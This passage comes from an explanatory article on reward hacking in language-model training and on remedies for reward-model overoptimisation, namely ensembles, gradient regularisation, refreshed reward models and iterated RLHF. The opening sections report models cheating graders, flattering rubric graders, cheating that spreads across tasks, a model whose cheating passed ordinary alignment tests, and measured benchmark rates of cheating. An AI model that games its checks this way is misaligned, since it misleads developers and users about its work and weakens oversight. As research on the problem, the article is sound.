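The essay on Astral Codex Ten suggests that a model may treat cheating a grader as a way to get through training, rather than as evidence that it is a bad character. In 2025, Evans and colleagues fine-tuned a model to write insecure code, and it began to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. It did not do so when the user had an innocent reason for wanting the code, such as a class on computer security. The essay's explanation fits the effect of the prompts in the November 2025 study, but it remains a conjecture about Hacker-Opus.

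Cheating spreads readily from one gradable task to another. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning on examples of cheating that did minor harm raised the rate of successful cheating that did serious harm from 28% to 78%. The tasks were artificial and similar in structure, and the models learned from examples rather than from a reward.

The same essay describes two ideas about why habits from different rewards spread differently. The pseudonymous writer Nostalgebraist distinguishes reflexes, such as an attention-seeking writing style, from multi-step plans for reaching a goal. On this view, reflexes appear everywhere, while a plan to cheat appears only where it would help. The goblins fit the description of a reflex, and Hacker-Opus fits that of a planner. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, instead distinguishes automatic graders, which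 a model can hack, from graders that apply a rubric, which it can only flatter or game. A model may treat people more like rubric graders, and so misbehave towards them more subtly.

It is only partly reassuring if misbehaviour is confined to settings that look graded, because a programmer who asks an agent to make a set of tests pass has created something much like a training environment. Qi and colleagues also warn that ordinary alignment tests showed little sign of a problem with Hacker-Opus, so good results on such tests are weak evidence that a similar model is aligned.

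### How common is the habit in current models?

Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for developers and governments, launched a set of public benchmarks on 1 December 2026, including one that measures how often models reward-hack. Gray Swan pays for these public evaluations itself but also does private work for AI companies.

Over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, Grok 4.7 was at 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was at 62.8%. Gray Swan's own announcement gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for a slightly different list of OpenAI and Anthropic models.

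Even a low rate of cheating can matter for an agent that works all day. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet opportunities to cheat many times a day in ordinary work. With 20 opportunities a day, a model that cheats at a rate of 0.8% would do so about once every six days, and one with a rate of 62.8% would do so 12 or 13 times a day.

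Some of the most capable models rarely cheated, so current training methods do not inevitably produce the habit. But the benchmark compares finished models built with different pretrained models, data and combinations of rewards, so it cannot show which reward caused the habit or which change reduced it. A low rate of cheating also does not prove that a model no longer seeks a high score, because a reward-seeking model would avoid cheating if it predicted that this particular grader would penalise it.

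## Can the limit be raised during training?

When a learned reward model limits a policy, developers can restrain training or collect more information about the true reward. A restraint changes how far, or in which direction, training optimizes the existing reward. The most familiar restraint is the KL penalty, which acted like early stopping in Gao and colleagues' experiments. New information comes from outside the existing data, such as from fresh comparisons, audits of accepted answers, or a checked rule that limits the learned score.

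Suppose users would most like answers that cite a source, but no answer in the preference data cites one. A restraint can keep the policy away from garbled text that the reward model overrates, but it can't teach the policy to cite sources, because the data doesn't show that people like them. Adding a few hundred comparisons between answers with and without sources could teach the policy to cite them.

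A restraint can still improve the finished policy, because a policy that exploits its reward model's errors ends up well below the data ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived. A good restraint brings the policy closer to that ceiling but cannot raise the ceiling, which applies to any use of a fixed set of comparisons.

### Scoring with several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models that all score the same response. If they make different mistakes, a response that fools one of them will probably not fool the others. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores:

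- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean − λ · variance, where the variance measures how much the models disagree and λ sets the penalty for disagreement

The following scores are invented, with λ at 0.5. One model badly overrates the garbled answer, and all three overrate the padded list.

| Response | True reward | Three models' scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 · variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
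| Clear answer | 2 | 1.8, 2.0, 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Garbled answer | 0 | 0.5, 1.0, 6.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| Padded list | 1 | 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.00 |

The mean ranks the garbled answer above the clear one, while the other two methods rank the clear one higher. All three rank the padded list first, because the models give it similarly high scores.

Coste and colleagues reused the experimental design of Gao and colleagues (2022) with a 1.4-billion-parameter policy and ensembles of five reward models. The models in each ensemble learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the random starting values of their last layer and the order of the data. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, to imitate disagreement between people.

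With best-of-n sampling, the true reward never fell when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking their minimum or penalizing their variance, even at n = 12,500. When the scores were averaged, it fell if the labels were noisy. With 44-million-parameter reward models, ensembles raised the final true reward above a single model's by about 30% when the labels were clean and about 75% when they were noisy.

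PPO still overoptimised the ensembles to some extent. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 stopped this without visibly reducing quality. With a single reward model, the coefficient had to be 20 times as large, and the policy improved much less.

### Errors that every model shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favourable conclusion using preferences from real people. They pretrained the same language model five times with different random seeds, then turned each copy into five reward models. This let them compare ensembles built from a single pretraining run with ensembles built from different runs.

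On ordinary test pairs from the two preference datasets, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate. But when two models with different pretraining chose the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models with the same pretraining agreed more often, including in giving high scores to responses that the other models scored lower.

The more varied ensembles therefore worked better. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-n with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model beat the starting policy in 85.3% of comparisons. An ensemble whose members shared pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately raised it to 90%. These win rates come from a larger reward model trained on the same preferences.

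Even the varied ensembles did not prevent reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues found five habits that all the members rewarded:

- A policy trained to be helpful gave about half its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the preference data had that form.
- A policy trained to summarise well doubled the length of its summaries and copied longer passages from the posts.
- A policy trained for factual consistency wrote very short summaries and left out numbers.

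The ensembles failed for the same reason as in the padded-list example. Disagreement between reward models is a useful warning near the training data, but far from it the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The first study may have missed such errors because the network that judged its policies had also labelled the reward models' training data, and would have shared any mistaken preferences they learned from it.

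Pretraining five models also takes a lot of computation. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes designs that need less, in which the reward models share most of their parameters or developers average several models into one. However, Eisenstein and colleagues found that models sharing a pretrained network are less varied.

### Avoiding sharp peaks in the reward

Gradient regularisation restrains a policy without using a second reward model or tying the policy to the reference policy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) starts from the idea that similar answers usually deserve similar scores. If a few stray brackets raise an answer's score from 1 to 5, at least one score is probably wrong. A policy that earns its reward this way is at a sharp peak, where small changes to its parameters change the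 reward a lot.

Their method maximises

average proxy reward − γ · ‖g‖²

where g is the gradient of the average proxy reward with respect to the policy's parameters, and γ sets the strength of the restraint. Suppose γ is 0.02. A policy with a reward of 5 and a gradient of length 10 scores 5 − 2 = 3. A policy with a reward of 4 and a gradient of length 2 scores 3.92, so training favours it. The gradient is zero at the top of any peak, but a policy must climb steep slopes to reach a narrow one.

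The method applies the penalty by computing the gradient twice, once at the current parameters and once after a small step along the first gradient. The difference between the two gradients indicates which way the slope becomes gentler. Both calculations use the same responses, so the method adds little computation. In one setup with eight processors, generating the responses took 7.4 seconds per step, and the penalty increased the update time from 0.06 to 0.15 seconds.

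Ackermann and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2.5 models with three kinds of reward. The first row of the table shows win rates against reference answers on general requests, and the other two show accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Reward | Policy size | Before | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 3 billion | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
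| Program that checks the answer | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model as judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The judge was a small language model that was given the correct answer but still gave high scores to wrong responses. Without a restraint, policies learned to trigger these errors with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Gradient regularisation prevented most of the damage, but the policy was still less accurate than one trained with the program and no restraint.

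When the program supplied the reward, the policy earned separate rewards for a correct answer and for the right format. Gradient regularisation made it follow the format slightly less often but answer correctly more often. On MATH, a harder problem set, ordinary training improved a 1.5-billion-parameter policy at every level of difficulty for 250 steps. After that, its accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions fell from 15.2% to 14.3%, while with gradient regularisation it rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues count this neglect of hard questions as a kind of reward hacking. That stretches the term, since the checker rewarded nothing wrong, but the result does show that gradient regularisation can help when the reward is accurate.

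Their theory covers continuous actions rather than text, and it explains only errors that form sharp peaks. A reward model that slightly overrates every additional sentence may have no sharp peak, so the penalty might not stop answers from getting longer. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method could favour flat regions where the reward is wrong, though they did not see this happen.

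### Frozen and refreshed reward models

Researchers saw the danger of freezing a learned reward before anyone applied RLHF to language models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues' Pong agent learned to rally endlessly when its reward predictor received no new comparisons. Coste and colleagues also cite a 2018 study of Atari games by Ibarz and colleagues as early evidence of overoptimisation. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) gives a reason this happens with language models. The reward model learns from the starting policy's responses, few of which are very good, so it is least reliable at the high scores that training pushes the policy towards.

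Labelling the current policy's responses provides information where the reward model lacks it. The proof of the data ceiling does not cover comparisons collected this way.

*D2PO* (Singhal, Lambert and colleagues, 2024) tested whether refreshing the reward model is worthwhile when the number of labels is fixed. It used four artificial tasks whose true reward a program could compute. In one, the policy had to fit as many words as possible from a list of 30 into a short text.

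Training with D2PO works as follows.

1. The policy and a reward model both start from the same 1,600 comparisons.
2. The policy writes pairs of responses, the reward model labels them, and the policy trains on them with DPO.
3. At intervals, the true reward labels a small selection of these pairs, usually ones that the reward model found hard to separate.
4. The reward model trains on the new labels, and the cycle repeats.

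Depending on the task, 1,000 to 4,000 labels came from the true reward during training, and 16,000 to 64,000 came from the reward model. The methods with frozen data received the same total number of true labels, but all on responses from the starting policy.

The methods with frozen data did much worse. In a separate test, Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on 50,000 comparisons and then froze it. As the policy changed, the reward model's accuracy on the policy's current responses declined on most tasks, and at some points it was no better than guessing. The refreshed reward models stayed accurate, and some improved, even though they were trained on far fewer comparisons.

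Refreshing the reward model also reduced the number of labels needed on the word-list task. D2PO reached a reported score of about 35 with about 100 new labels, compared with about 300 when the policy trained only on the true labels. This comparison calls for some caution because the task's stated maximum score is 30. On a task with mathematical expressions, D2PO had no clear advantage over training directly on fresh labels.

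The results with realistic requests were weaker. With a budget of 500 GPT-4 labels, which cost $60 per run, D2PO raised a 7-billion-parameter policy's reward further than the alternatives did, but no approach was consistently better on AlpacaEval. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the rewards they trained on did not match what that benchmark measures. Although fresh labels can correct a reward model's mistakes, they cannot fix a mismatch between the labeller's preferences and the users'.

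### How many rounds help?

Developers can repeat the whole RLHF process instead of refreshing the reward model throughout a run. In each round, they collect comparisons of the latest policy's responses, train a new reward model and optimise a policy against it.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) studied four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. A 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human labellers and compared responses to 1,000 instructions per round. They ran most setups with eight random seeds.

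The true reward rose with each round in the best setup, and the gap between true and proxy rewards narrowed. After the first round, a policy that drifted more than about 200 nats had a negative true reward. After four rounds, the true reward stayed positive even at high drift. For most setups, the gains became small after the third round, and every setup still had some overoptimisation after the fourth.

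Gao and colleagues estimate that retraining over k stretches of a run adds b · d · log k, which also implies shrinking gains. Going from one stretch to two adds 0.69 · b · d, a third adds another 0.41 · b · d, and a fourth another 0.29 · b · d. The comparison is only rough because the formula describes one continuous run, whereas the best policies in the 2025 experiments restarted every round.

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round, pooling gave the reward model four times as much data as in the first, so the improvement did not come only from fresher responses. But a reward model trained on only the latest 1,000 instructions still did much better than the first one, so fresher responses helped even without more data.

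The policy's starting point also mattered, and restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable choice. A policy that continued from the previous round kept the faults it had learned, overoptimised again in the second round and never recovered. Wolf and colleagues also tried averaging the reward models from all rounds. With 70-million-parameter reward models, this was no better than using only the latest one, but with 160-million-parameter models it came close to the results of pooled data.

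Three rounds are not always enough. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) built a model whose better answers tended to contain an irrelevant word. Labellers preferred those answers for their quality, but the reward model learned to favour the word as well. Over the first three rounds, nearly all the policy's answers came to include it. The word spread more slowly in the fourth round and much more slowly in the fifth. By then, both answers in many of the new comparisons contained the word, so it no longer predicted which one people preferred. The fifth policy's quality also improved more slowly. Hahm and colleagues created this problem deliberately and leave open whether it occurs in ordinary training.

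### How retraining can reinforce an error

Retraining creates a feedback loop, because the policy's responses determine what the next reward model learns from. Wang and colleagues warn that a policy and its evaluator can settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analysed the loop mathematically. They compared ordinary training, which treats the reward model as fixed, with training that takes its next update into account. The second kind maximises

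proxy reward + effect of labelling this response on the policy's later reward

Suppose the reward model gives a padded answer 3 and a sound answer 2. Ordinary training favours the padded answer. But if labellers then judge the padded answer, the next reward model will score similar answers lower. If that would reduce the policy's later reward by 1.5, the padded answer brings a total of only 1.5, less than the sound answer's 2.

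Ordinary training leaves out the second term, so the policy keeps moving towards overrated responses, and the next reward model learns mainly from those. Gauthier and colleagues found in small simulations that this was most likely to lead to collapse when the reward model was too simple to represent the true reward. Such a model may be able to correct one error only by introducing another. They propose approximating the missing term with a penalty, and report that it prevented the collapse in simulations and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The penalty only restrains the policy, so it helps developers use new labels well but does not replace them.

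### Costs and scale

The remedies differ most in whether people have to keep labelling during training.

| Remedy | New labels | Extra computation | Largest models in the experiments above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five | None | Training and running five reward models | 3 billion parameters |
| Gradient regularisation | None | A second gradient at every step | 3 billion |
| D2PO | The same total, partly collected during training | Frequent updates of the reward model | 7 billion |
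| Repeated rounds | A new batch in every round | New reward model and policy in every round | 7 billion |

Pooling data across repeated rounds further increases the compute needed for training. With four equal batches, the four reward models process ten batches in total if each is trained on all the data so far, but four if each is trained on only the latest batch. Both approaches need the same number of labels. DeepSeek gave the resources needed for retraining as one reason to avoid learned rewards for reasoning.

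Even so, production systems rarely go through RLHF only once, and developers keep updating the preference data and reward models, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example, covering 15 generations of models for the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team collected new conversations and annotations for each generation. The main reward models had 70 billion parameters, ten times as many as the largest models in the table.

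Meta released eight of the generations to the public and compared them with a baseline in seven-day trials. Seven of the eight increased both how widely people used the characters (by up to 8.8%) and how deeply (by up to 19.4%). The share of instructions the models followed also rose, from 59.2% to 84.8%. The team took precautions against reward hacking, such as leaving out pairs that differed too much in length or number of emojis. It also judged new models partly with a second type of preference model that had not supplied the training reward.

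These gains continued well beyond the third round, but they don't contradict the small experiments. Nie and colleagues changed the data, the training and the product's features between generations, and they had no parallel series of models with a frozen reward model for comparison. They also optimized for engagement, which can rise without users being better off. More rounds of fresh engagement data would not correct that mismatch.
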